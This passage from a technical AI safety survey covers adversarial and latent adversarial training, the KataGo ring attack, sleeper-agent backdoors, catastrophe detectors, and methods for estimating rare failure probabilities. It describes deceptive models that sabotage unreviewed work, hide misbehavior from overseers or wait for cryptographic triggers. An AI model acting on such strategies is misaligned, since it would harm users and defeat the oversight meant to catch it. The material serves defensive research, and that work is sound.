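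These were failures of comprehension, which Christiano would call benign. Ziegler thought a better experiment would use a failure that takes skill to commit, so that a capable model could avoid it by not doing it. One reader found that GPT-3 recognized the exploding eyes when it worked through the passage step by step. A Redwood researcher replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage came from an attack on a different model. The relevant test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools. Redwood's experiment is decent evidence that adversarial training doesn't easily produce robustness, but weak evidence about what a larger model and many more rounds could achieve.

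### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

Researchers have tried both in the board game Go, where programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary on many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights.

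Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This adversary trained with 0.13 percent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule preventing the early pass and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to let it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

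Both adversaries play Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat them. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore a very poor guide to its performance against an opponent trained to exploit its weaknesses.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions typical of the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defense in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and found that the program never lost to the original adversary. They also trained a second program through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving, but new adversaries beat both programs.

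| Defense | New adversary | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing power as a share of the defense's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on attack positions | New kind of attack | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Variant of the ring attack | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Another variant of the ring attack | 81% | Under 5% |

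As a third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, but the ring attack beat the resulting program too.

The defenses helped somewhat. The adversary that won 90 percent of its games won only 42 percent when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move. But most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring attack, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid. The programs apparently learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general, much as Redwood's classifier learned particular tricks. Defenses generally do much worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the attacks used in training.

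Go ought to be an easy case, because each player has a limited set of moves, the game is adversarial by nature, and a program can play robustly without playing worse on average. The results therefore count against an assumption that *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* attributes to many safety researchers, that robustness will come naturally as systems become more capable. They apply less directly to deliberate failures, since KataGo loses because it misjudges a position. Go also has nothing like the wide margin that Christiano hopes to leave between ordinary behavior and catastrophe.

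### Describing situations instead of building them

Christiano's pseudo-inputs are descriptions of inputs, which are easier for an adversary to produce than the inputs themselves. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Training against such descriptions is the original form of relaxed adversarial training.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives two conditions for a useful set of descriptions. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist. The first condition rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the assistant want to kill everyone", because no model could be expected to behave well on inputs defined by its own misbehavior.

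In Hubinger's version, the adversary is an overseer made by amplifying the model, such as a person working with many copies of it. The overseer proposes a description of a situation in which the model seems especially likely to misbehave. It can't run the model on a description, so it uses its understanding of how the model works to judge whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation. If the overseer decides that it would, the model receives a penalty in training.

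A yes-or-no penalty would treat a far-fetched situation the same as a common one, so Hubinger uses the weighting by likelihood described earlier. If *α*(*x*) means that input *x* fits the description and *D* is the deployment distribution, the penalty is

$$L(M)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,\alpha(x)\,]\times\Pr_{x\sim D}[\,M\text{ behaves unacceptably on }x\mid\alpha(x)\,]$$

The overseer estimates both probabilities. Suppose nobody reviews 2 percent of the engineering assistant's projects, and the assistant would sabotage one in 1,000 of those. The penalty for "projects that nobody reviews" is then two in 100,000. A set of forged documents might always make the assistant misbehave, but if they appear in only one project in a trillion, the penalty is one in a trillion. The adversary would therefore propose the unreviewed projects.

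The penalty is the chance that an input both fits the description and leads to misbehavior, so it can't exceed the total failure rate, but it can be much lower. If ten separate situations each cause failures on one project in 1,000, the largest penalty for any one of them is 0.1 percent, while the total failure rate is 1 percent. A description that covered all ten would raise the penalty to 1 percent. The adversary could even propose "any input on which the model misbehaves", which would give the right total, but the overseer would have to do all the work of estimating it.

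If the model is already misaligned, an overseer made from it may be misaligned too. Hubinger suggests making the overseer from a trusted older version of the model, and checking often enough that no new version learns to fool it between checks. If the overseer finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before then.

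Even with a trustworthy overseer, the approach works only if several conditions hold. When the overseer estimates a failure rate below *ε*, the true rate must be below *ε*. For any model with a higher rate, some description must exist that would convince the overseer of the danger, and the adversary must be able to find it without too much difficulty. Training must also be able to find a good model that the overseer can confidently identify as good. Hubinger thinks this last condition may be the hardest to meet. An overseer that is suspicious by default can reject a bad model without knowing exactly what is wrong with it, but it will also reject a good model that it doesn't understand. The approach therefore depends on transparency tools, which would have to give the overseer more information about the model than the model itself has.

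One reader doubted that the adversary could find the situations in which a model would misbehave, because thinking of a dangerous situation is usually harder than recognizing one. But a model that plans to misbehave under some condition must already represent that condition somehow, so an overseer with good enough tools could find it in the model. This reply doesn't cover Hubinger's case of a model that turns deceptive only later, because such a model has no plan yet for the overseer to find.

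Another reader worried that training on a flawed check would teach a model to hide its misbehavior, since it could lower its penalty either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the overseer misses. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive, when the danger is still ordinary overfitting to an imperfect score. He hoped to use that period to enforce an easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia.

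Christiano saw the same danger in training against any failure that transparency tools reveal. After many rounds, training might leave only the failures that people can't understand. He thought that unless developers had great faith in their tools, they should treat a potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project. This is sound advice. A check that developers keep out of training remains better evidence about the model, although they then can't use it to correct the model directly.

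### Perturbing a network's internal activations

Latent adversarial training relaxes the adversary's task in a way that developers can already run. The adversary changes the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let *f* be the part of the network before a chosen layer and *g* the part after it, so that the model's answer to *x* is *g*(*f*(*x*)). The objective becomes

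$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The only difference from the first formula is where the adversary adds *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>. This suits language models because an adversary can change activations by tiny amounts but has to change text by whole tokens. Casper and colleagues also expected later layers to represent concepts more abstractly, so that perturbing them might trigger a harmful behavior that would otherwise need a very specific prompt. They used the perturbations to stand in for failures that developers haven't thought of, without assuming that real attackers could reach the activations.

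To test this, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in several models, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training and random perturbations. On images, latent training gave the best tradeoffs between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack. Ordinary adversarial training with small pixel changes left most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to those attacks than before. On text from Redwood's injury project, latent training was only about 1 percent better by the researchers' measure. With a language model, some runs of both latent and ordinary adversarial training made a planted backdoor more effective.

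Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific target. For each prompt, it looks for the perturbation that makes a chosen harmful answer *ỹ*<sub>*i*</sub> most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give a harmless answer despite the perturbation. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses this method as a comparison. In its setup, the adversary refines its perturbations for 16 steps at four depths in the network, the developer adjusts the weights for four steps, and the whole training lasts 500 steps.

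Sheshadri and colleagues tested their version on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with six kinds of attack, including direct requests for harmful help. Their defense combined refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, with perturbations to the input word representations and the deeper layers.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Average success rate of the six attacks | Success rate of the most effective attack | Score on a general knowledge test |
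|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training only | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

The method also took little compute. On an older model, it did as well as or better than a strong form of adversarial training on nearly every measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. But the researchers still found prompts by hand that got past the defended Llama 3, so the low success rates apply only to the six kinds of attack tested, and other attacks might succeed more often.

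### The sleeper-agents result

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues described a "sleeper agent", a language model they had given a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor instead of removing it. A natural explanation is that an adversary that doesn't know the trigger finds inputs that only resemble it. Training on those inputs can teach the model to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so the harmful behavior survives and becomes harder to find.

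Sheshadri and colleagues then showed that latent training could remove planted backdoors more effectively, even when the trigger was unknown. They added it to a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and needed only a vague description of the harmful response. The added protection somewhat weakened performance on ordinary prompts. For one backdoor, the model's average score on these prompts was 3.08 with latent training and 3.56 without it, though both were above the original 2.64.

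Sheshadri and colleagues showed that latent training, which is adversarial training on a model's activations, can remove a backdoor that adversarial training on inputs can fail to remove. This is an important correction to the 2024 finding. They also suggested that latent training solves the sleeper-agent problem, which is too strong if the problem includes deceptive models whose aims arose during training. The researchers knew roughly what harmful response to train against, and they could check their success by supplying the trigger they had planted. A developer facing a naturally deceptive model might not know the response or the trigger.

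Later work has reduced the compute needed for latent training and applied it to new kinds of data. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses random perturbations in critical layers for only 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model to preserve its abilities. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a better balance between robustness and compute than training all of a model's weights. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes a model toward agreeing with statements that express undesirable traits, and the model learns to keep disagreeing.

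### From activations back to real inputs

A latent attack can succeed even when no real input would cause the same failure. Casper and colleagues point out that a network's layers usually can't produce every possible pattern of activations. For example, the first layer of a toy network might take a single number *x* and output the pair (*x*, *x*²). An adversary could push the activations to (1, −1), but no real number has a negative square, so a failure there could never occur in use. Training against impossible states may waste some of the network's capacity. Casper and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping each perturbed activation within the range that appears in ordinary examples, but a combination of ordinary values can still be impossible.

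Robustness to latent attacks can, in principle, imply something about real inputs. If the model behaves acceptably under every perturbation of size *ε* or less around the activations for *x*<sub>0</sub>, it also behaves acceptably on every real input *x* that satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(x_0)\|\le\varepsilon$$

This includes inputs that nobody knows how to construct. In the toy network, perturbations of size 1 around *x*<sub>0</sub> = 0 cover every input between about −0.79 and 0.79. They don't cover *x* = 1, because its activations, (1, 1), are about 1.41 away from those of *x*<sub>0</sub>. Likewise, a backdoor trigger in a language model could move the activations far outside the range used in training, and developers who don't know the trigger can't measure how far.

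The implication also requires the model to behave well under every perturbation within the limit, and latent training doesn't establish that. Its adversary takes a limited number of gradient steps, so it can miss a harmful perturbation just as an ordinary adversary can miss a harmful prompt.

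## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample

A developer who can't find a failure may still be able to estimate how likely it is. This problem is called low-probability estimation. Given a model *M*, a distribution *D* of inputs and a failure predicate *F*, the task is to estimate

$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,F(x,M(x))=1\,]$$

when *p* is far below one over the number of runs anyone can afford. With 65,000 runs, ordinary sampling almost always returns zero, whether the true rate is one in 10<sup>10</sup> or one in 10<sup>20</sup>. At a billion uses a day, the first rate means a failure about every ten days, and the second means one in about 270 million years.

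The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that such estimates could expose deceptive models. Even a model that is excellent at recognizing tests will occasionally mistake one for a real opportunity to cause harm. If it does so once in a trillion tests, testers will never see it. But an honest model would practically never design a working doomsday device by accident, because that takes a long series of correct steps. The estimate therefore only has to be precise enough to distinguish one in a trillion from practically zero.

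### Catastrophe detectors

ARC's default plan for its catastrophe detector, the failure predicate, is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine each action that the stronger model proposes. The weaker system would get more time to think, question the stronger model about every part of the plan and run its own experiments. It could also treat anything it didn't understand as dangerous. ARC assumes that these checks are practical during training but would take too many resources to run on every action after release. Blocking an action can also be disastrous if there is no safe alternative.

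A detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it recognizes one disastrous plan in 1,000, it registers a true rate of one in a billion as one in a trillion, which is still far more than an honest model would produce. The approach fails if the stronger model can identify disastrous actions that the detector has no chance of recognizing. It also fails if harmless actions set off the detector more often than a deceptive model slips up. ARC has put little work into these problems because it thinks the estimation itself is more likely to fail.

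### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. Testers draw inputs from another distribution, *Q*, that favors dangerous inputs, and they weight each failure by how common the input is in *D* compared with *Q*:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x,M(x))\right]$$

Suppose that one project description in a million concerns a virus laboratory, and that the engineering assistant proposes something disastrous for 2 percent of those. The failure rate is one in 50 million, so ordinary testing would take about 50 million descriptions to turn up one failure. Testers could instead draw 10,000 descriptions and make half of them about virus laboratories. They would see about 100 failures. Laboratories are 500,000 times as common in this sample as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000:

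$$\frac{100\times\frac{1}{500{,}000}}{10{,}000}=\frac{1}{50{,}000{,}000}$$

The estimate is correct on average as long as every failing input has some chance of being drawn, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. If the assistant also fails on one in a million of all other descriptions, the true rate is about 51 times higher. The 5,000 ordinary descriptions in the sample have only a 0.5 percent chance of including one of these failures. Otherwise, the estimate stays at one in 50 million. When such a failure does appear, it counts double because ordinary descriptions are half as common in the sample as in real use, and the estimate rises to about one in 5,000.

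Testers therefore need to know roughly where the failures are. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, importance sampling will give an estimated failure probability of zero unless somebody can supply those factors.

### Extrapolating from activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that work without any observed failures. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. A model "failed" if its top choice for the next token was one particular token, given random input of a certain kind, such as Python code or Spanish words. They selected tokens for which the probability of failure was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of input. Each method was allowed only about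 65,000 runs.

One importance sampling method chooses each input token separately, favoring tokens that raise the target's score. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The alternative is activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A more elaborate version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

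For example, suppose the target token appears only when both parts take unusual values, and each part does so once in 10,000 runs. If the two are independent, the token appears once in 100 million runs. The real runs will probably not include it, but they will include six or seven unusual values of each part. Combining these gives about 43 hits among 4.3 billion artificial combinations, which matches the true rate. If the two parts tend to be unusual together, the estimate is too low.

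Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a loss that depends only on the ratio between the true probability *p* and the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over eight kinds of input, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
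|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to score gaps | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, and its random-walk version did best on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Many more runs improved the decomposition only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. The decomposition's main weakness is therefore its assumption of independence.

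Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation methods for two reasons. First, searching for failing inputs is sometimes hopeless. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability of about one in 10<sup>77</sup>. Second, developers could train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate depends on finding failing inputs. An activation method could provide a training signal without finding any.

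The comparison tested conditions very different from those of a real catastrophe. The input tokens were independent, and a developer worried about a particular token could filter it out. Dangerous behavior by an AI agent would involve long outputs and many steps.

### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC's preferred approach starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how the activations are distributed after each layer in turn, through to the output, without running the network. The simplest version describes every layer's activations with bell curves, so it only has to track their averages and how they vary together.

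A small network shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Suppose each of 100 units receives an independent number from the standard normal distribution and applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network adds the results, and a total above 80 counts as a failure. Each unit's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, so the total has a mean of about 40 and a standard deviation of about 5.8. The failure threshold is therefore nearly 7 standard deviations above the mean, and approximating the total with a bell curve gives a failure probability of about three in a trillion.

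The true chance is about one in a billion, roughly 300 times higher. The units' outputs are lopsided because they can be large but never negative, and their total is still slightly lopsided. This hardly affects the probability of typical totals but has a large effect in the tail.

A better estimate also has to track the lopsidedness. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution's shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance and the third measures lopsidedness. For a bell curve, every cumulant after the second is zero. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, tracks the cumulants up to a chosen order from layer to layer. A higher order usually gives a more accurate estimate but takes more computation.

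Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the required error is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. The experiments mostly used ReLU, which the proof doesn't cover.

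In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms beat sampling over a range of computing budgets spanning up to a factor of ten million, and in some cases matched its error with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was about a thousandfold in networks with two hidden layers. In networks with eight, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

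To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a rule that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability drops below one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30 percent at probabilities 100 times lower, or about two in a million. It still beat the other methods until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

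These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized them for the hardware. That problem is fixable, but the results also cover only networks with random weights, which is a more serious limitation because safety guarantees are needed for trained networks.

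### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that works at the start might be extended through training one step at a time. ARC expects this extension to be much harder. High-order cumulants matter little in a random network, but training can make particular ones important, and an algorithm that drops them may miss the behavior that training produced.

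An estimator that works through the layers one at a time can also lose track of where information came from. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and whose second layer computes the same function again and checks whether the answers match. The answers always match, but an estimator that can't analyze the function treats them as independent coin flips and puts the chance of a match at 50 percent. For this reason, ARC considers the strict layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and thinks the estimator has to consider all the layers together.

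Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* states the general goal as the matching sampling principle. It says that for every kind of network, there is an estimator that does at least as well as sampling if it receives an explanation of the particular network's structure. If *G* is the estimate and *M*(*x*) is a number, the estimator may take as long as 1/*ε*² runs of the network, and its squared error must satisfy

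$$\big(G-\mathbb{E}[M(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}[M(x)]$$

The right-hand side is the error expected from 1/*ε*² random samples. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights, and people don't have to understand it. ARC's final version requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

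The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it bases its estimate on the network's structure and doesn't generalize from examples. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would suggest that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator would apply that result only to those 100 inputs, unless the network's structure gave grounds for extending it to others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is a guide for research and not yet a precise conjecture.

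An estimator that only matched sampling would not help with rare failures, because sampling is too unlikely to find them. But ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, suppose the catastrophe detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to find a case. An estimator that uses the independence can measure each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

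The method also depends on finding the explanation. ARC hopes to build it alongside the network, updating it whenever training updates the weights. If this cost as much as training itself, it would double the total cost, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe. There is little evidence so far that this can be done. In late 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

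### Estimates for working language models

Other researchers have made faster progress on trained models by improving the search for failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, hold the prompt fixed and ask how often random variation in the model's answer leads to a rare event. They adjust a copy of the model's weights until the copy produces the event often, then sample from the copy and correct the result by importance sampling. The correction for an answer *y* of *L* tokens is a product over its tokens:

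$$\frac{D(y)}{Q(y)}=\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{D(y_l\mid y_{<l})}{Q(y_l\mid y_{<l})}$$

Here *D* is the original model and *Q* is the copy. Small differences at each token can multiply into very large corrections, so training also penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original. The penalty gets stronger when the corrections vary too much. A copy that learned only one way of producing the event would miss the others, just as the testers in the laboratory example missed failures elsewhere.

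Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion weights. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in the answer. For such events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as sampling, counting the training of the copy. The standard required 95 percent of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The gains were smaller for harder events.

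| Event, GPT-2 Small, answers of ten tokens | Probability | Efficiency compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| "the", "was" and "connect", in that order | 1.3 in a million | 35 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect", in any order | 3.7 in a million | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "and", in that order | 2.6 in a thousand | 0.02 times |

Much of the difference comes from how rare the events are. Sampling takes less compute when an event is more common, but training the copy takes about as much either way, so the method is worth using only for very rare events.

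The search also needs a score that can guide training before the event has ever happened. Such a score is easy to find for a single token, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step. For an event such as an agent deleting a company's database, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a step the deletion requires, such as issuing a delete command. The results are strong evidence that the search can reach very rare events when such a score exists, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought of.

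Another strategy, called splitting, breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. An event with a probability of one in 100 million can be split into eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. The software starts with random samples and keeps the 10% closest to the event. It makes varied copies of them that are all at least as close, keeps the closest 10% of those, and continues until some samples reach the event.

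Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to activations, using Wu and Hilton's models and inputs. They also questioned how researchers score such estimates. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so before scoring they adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Parulekar and Liu's alternative needs no adjustment:

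$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\eta)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number *η* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and *α* sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With *η* = 0, setting *α* to 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and setting it to 1.5 penalizes both kinds of error equally.

The choice of *α* changed the ranking. At 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. At 2, the decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate, which is penalized less at that setting. The importance sampling methods often found no failing inputs for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the best method depends on how it will be used. Someone checking for catastrophes may prefer a method that overestimates, but too many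 false alarms can also do harm. Splitting samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so it can badly underestimate a probability when the fit is poor in the tail.

Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations. RARETRAP, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It draws a short list of random numbers and uses a separate open model's table of tokens to turn the list into a prompt. Splitting then moves through these lists toward prompts that produce worse behavior. If each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, and 40 of 100 samples show the behavior after three stages, the estimate is

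$$0.1^3\times\frac{40}{100}=0.0004$$

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probabilities of extremely long answers and endless repetition, both of which waste computing resources. They tested ten open models for both problems and two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for long answers only. Some estimates took as few as 200 prompts. The probabilities apply to RARETRAP's artificial prompts, and the method does nothing to make those prompts resemble what people write. The probabilities also change when a different open model supplies the tokens. The researchers therefore present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates in real use.

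All of these methods estimate a probability under a stated distribution. The forecasts from near misses described earlier instead extrapolate how the risk grows as a model receives more queries.

### Why accurate estimates are impossible in general

No fast method is likely to give accurate estimates for every model. The Alignment Research Center explains why with 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables. For example:

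$$(x_1\lor\lnot x_3\lor x_4)\land(\lnot x_2\lor x_3\lor\lnot x_5)\land(x_2\lor\lnot x_4\lor x_5)$$

The first clause requires at least one of *x*<sub>1</sub> being true, *x*<sub>3</sub> being false, or *x*<sub>4</sub> being true. Of the 32 ways to set the five variables, 20 satisfy all three clauses, so a random setting has a 62.5 percent chance of working.

Checking every setting of the variables is feasible for a formula with five variables but not for one with 500. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can always decide whether a large 3-SAT formula has a solution. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe exactly when its input solves such a formula. If the formula has no solution, the failure rate is zero. If it has one solution among 500 variables, the rate is one in 2<sup>500</sup>. An estimate that was always within a factor of ten of the true rate would have to be zero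 in the first case and positive in the second, so it would solve 3-SAT. Sampling can easily show that both rates are below one in 1,000, but that doesn't reveal which formula has a solution.

A reasonable guess is still possible. A random setting satisfies any one clause with a probability of 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, the chance of satisfying *C* of them is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{C}$$

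For the example, this gives 67 percent, which is close to the true 62.5 percent. Using the formula's structure can improve the estimate. Suppose one variable appears in 20 clauses and setting it to true satisfies all of them. Half of all random settings do this, and the remaining clauses are about 14 times as likely to all be satisfied as the full list was. The estimate should therefore be about seven times as high.

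For formulas with randomly chosen clauses, the simple guess is exactly right on average, though it is wrong for almost every individual formula. It would be a very poor guess for a formula chosen because it has many solutions. Trained networks are more like the chosen formula, because training selects their weights for what the networks do.

ARC's hope depends on this selection. If training picked a formula with many solutions, then training used some information about the formula, using only resources the developers had. An estimator that followed the training process could, in principle, use the same information. A model that deliberately waits for an opportunity to do harm must also represent that opportunity somehow, as in the argument for relaxed adversarial training. ARC therefore wants estimates that reflect all the information the model has about its own future failures. It would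 accept errors about formulas whose solutions neither the model nor its training had any information about.

This is a sensible way to weaken the requirement, because the catastrophes ARC most wants to rule out are deliberate. But it replaces a mathematical obstacle with a research problem that ARC hasn't solved. Even if training used some information, it may not be possible to extract that information efficiently, and an accident could still depend on facts that neither the model nor its training captured.

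### Where the input distribution comes from

David Matolcsi, who took part in ARC's research on rare failures, has made three criticisms of low-probability estimation that would apply even to a perfect estimator. They concern correlations in the real world, the construction of suitable distributions, and triggers that no distribution will contain.

Correlations matter because the estimates often multiply small probabilities. Suppose the assistant does harm only when a user asks about a dangerous virus, the local hospitals are full and the news reports a panic. If each has a probability of one in a million, treating them as independent gives one in 10<sup>18</sup>. But an epidemic would cause all three at once, so the true figure could be close to one in a million. This correlation comes from how epidemics work, so an estimator based only on the assistant's mechanics could miss it.

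ARC's general answer is that the estimator should use whatever the model has learned. A model trained on years of news has probably learned that these events tend to occur together, and an explanation built alongside training could record that, but so far this is only a hope. Wu and colleagues list it as an open challenge to move from inputs defined by a simple formula to real data that researchers can only sample. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second AI model to define the input distribution. That would make the problem precise, but the estimate would then depend on how well the second model represents rare combinations, which have few examples in its training data.

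Constructing the distribution involves a tradeoff between coverage and realism. ARC suggests adding random noise to the training inputs to produce a wider range of situations. A uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every catastrophic one, but most of its inputs are nonsense, and the catastrophic ones may look nothing like those that occur in practice. A very wide distribution also contains the forged documents that would lead an honest assistant to open a dam. Wu and Hilton therefore say that the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that no model could meet it by accident.

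ARC also suggests using the testers' own methods to define the distribution, since any procedure that turns random numbers into test inputs defines one. If a team's procedure has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a catastrophic input, the team will almost certainly never find one, but an estimator might still detect the risk, which is an advantage over ordinary adversarial testing. However, the estimate applies only to the testers' procedure, and developers would still have to work out what it implies about real use.

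Triggers such as the factors of RSA-2048 are the hardest case. Even if a distribution included random primes of the right length, the chance of drawing a factor would be so small that even a tiny false-alarm rate in the catastrophe detector would hide it. ARC concedes that wider distributions and better testing will not catch every deceptive model. A model might pick a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve, or rely on a prediction about society that the testers can't make.

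ARC again replies that the estimator should match the model's knowledge. If the model predicts that somebody will publish the factors, the estimator should find that prediction and include it in the input distribution. ARC says this is closely related to its unsolved problem of getting a model to report its knowledge. The reply also assumes that the model makes such a prediction. Somebody who planted the trigger could know when it will appear, while the model can only recognize it. For networks that an adversary has designed, Wu and colleagues think an estimator would probably need access to the process that the adversary used to choose the weights, but an adversary has good reason to keep that process secret.

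## Why worst-case guarantees are hard to prove for neural networks

Estimating a network's failure rate does not settle whether anyone could prove that it never fails on any input in a stated set. Computer scientists call this kind of proof formal verification. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, and either proves that the property always holds or finds an input that violates it. Verifiers already produce proofs for small networks, but several obstacles make it hard to get a guarantee about a large language model, and some are much firmer than others.

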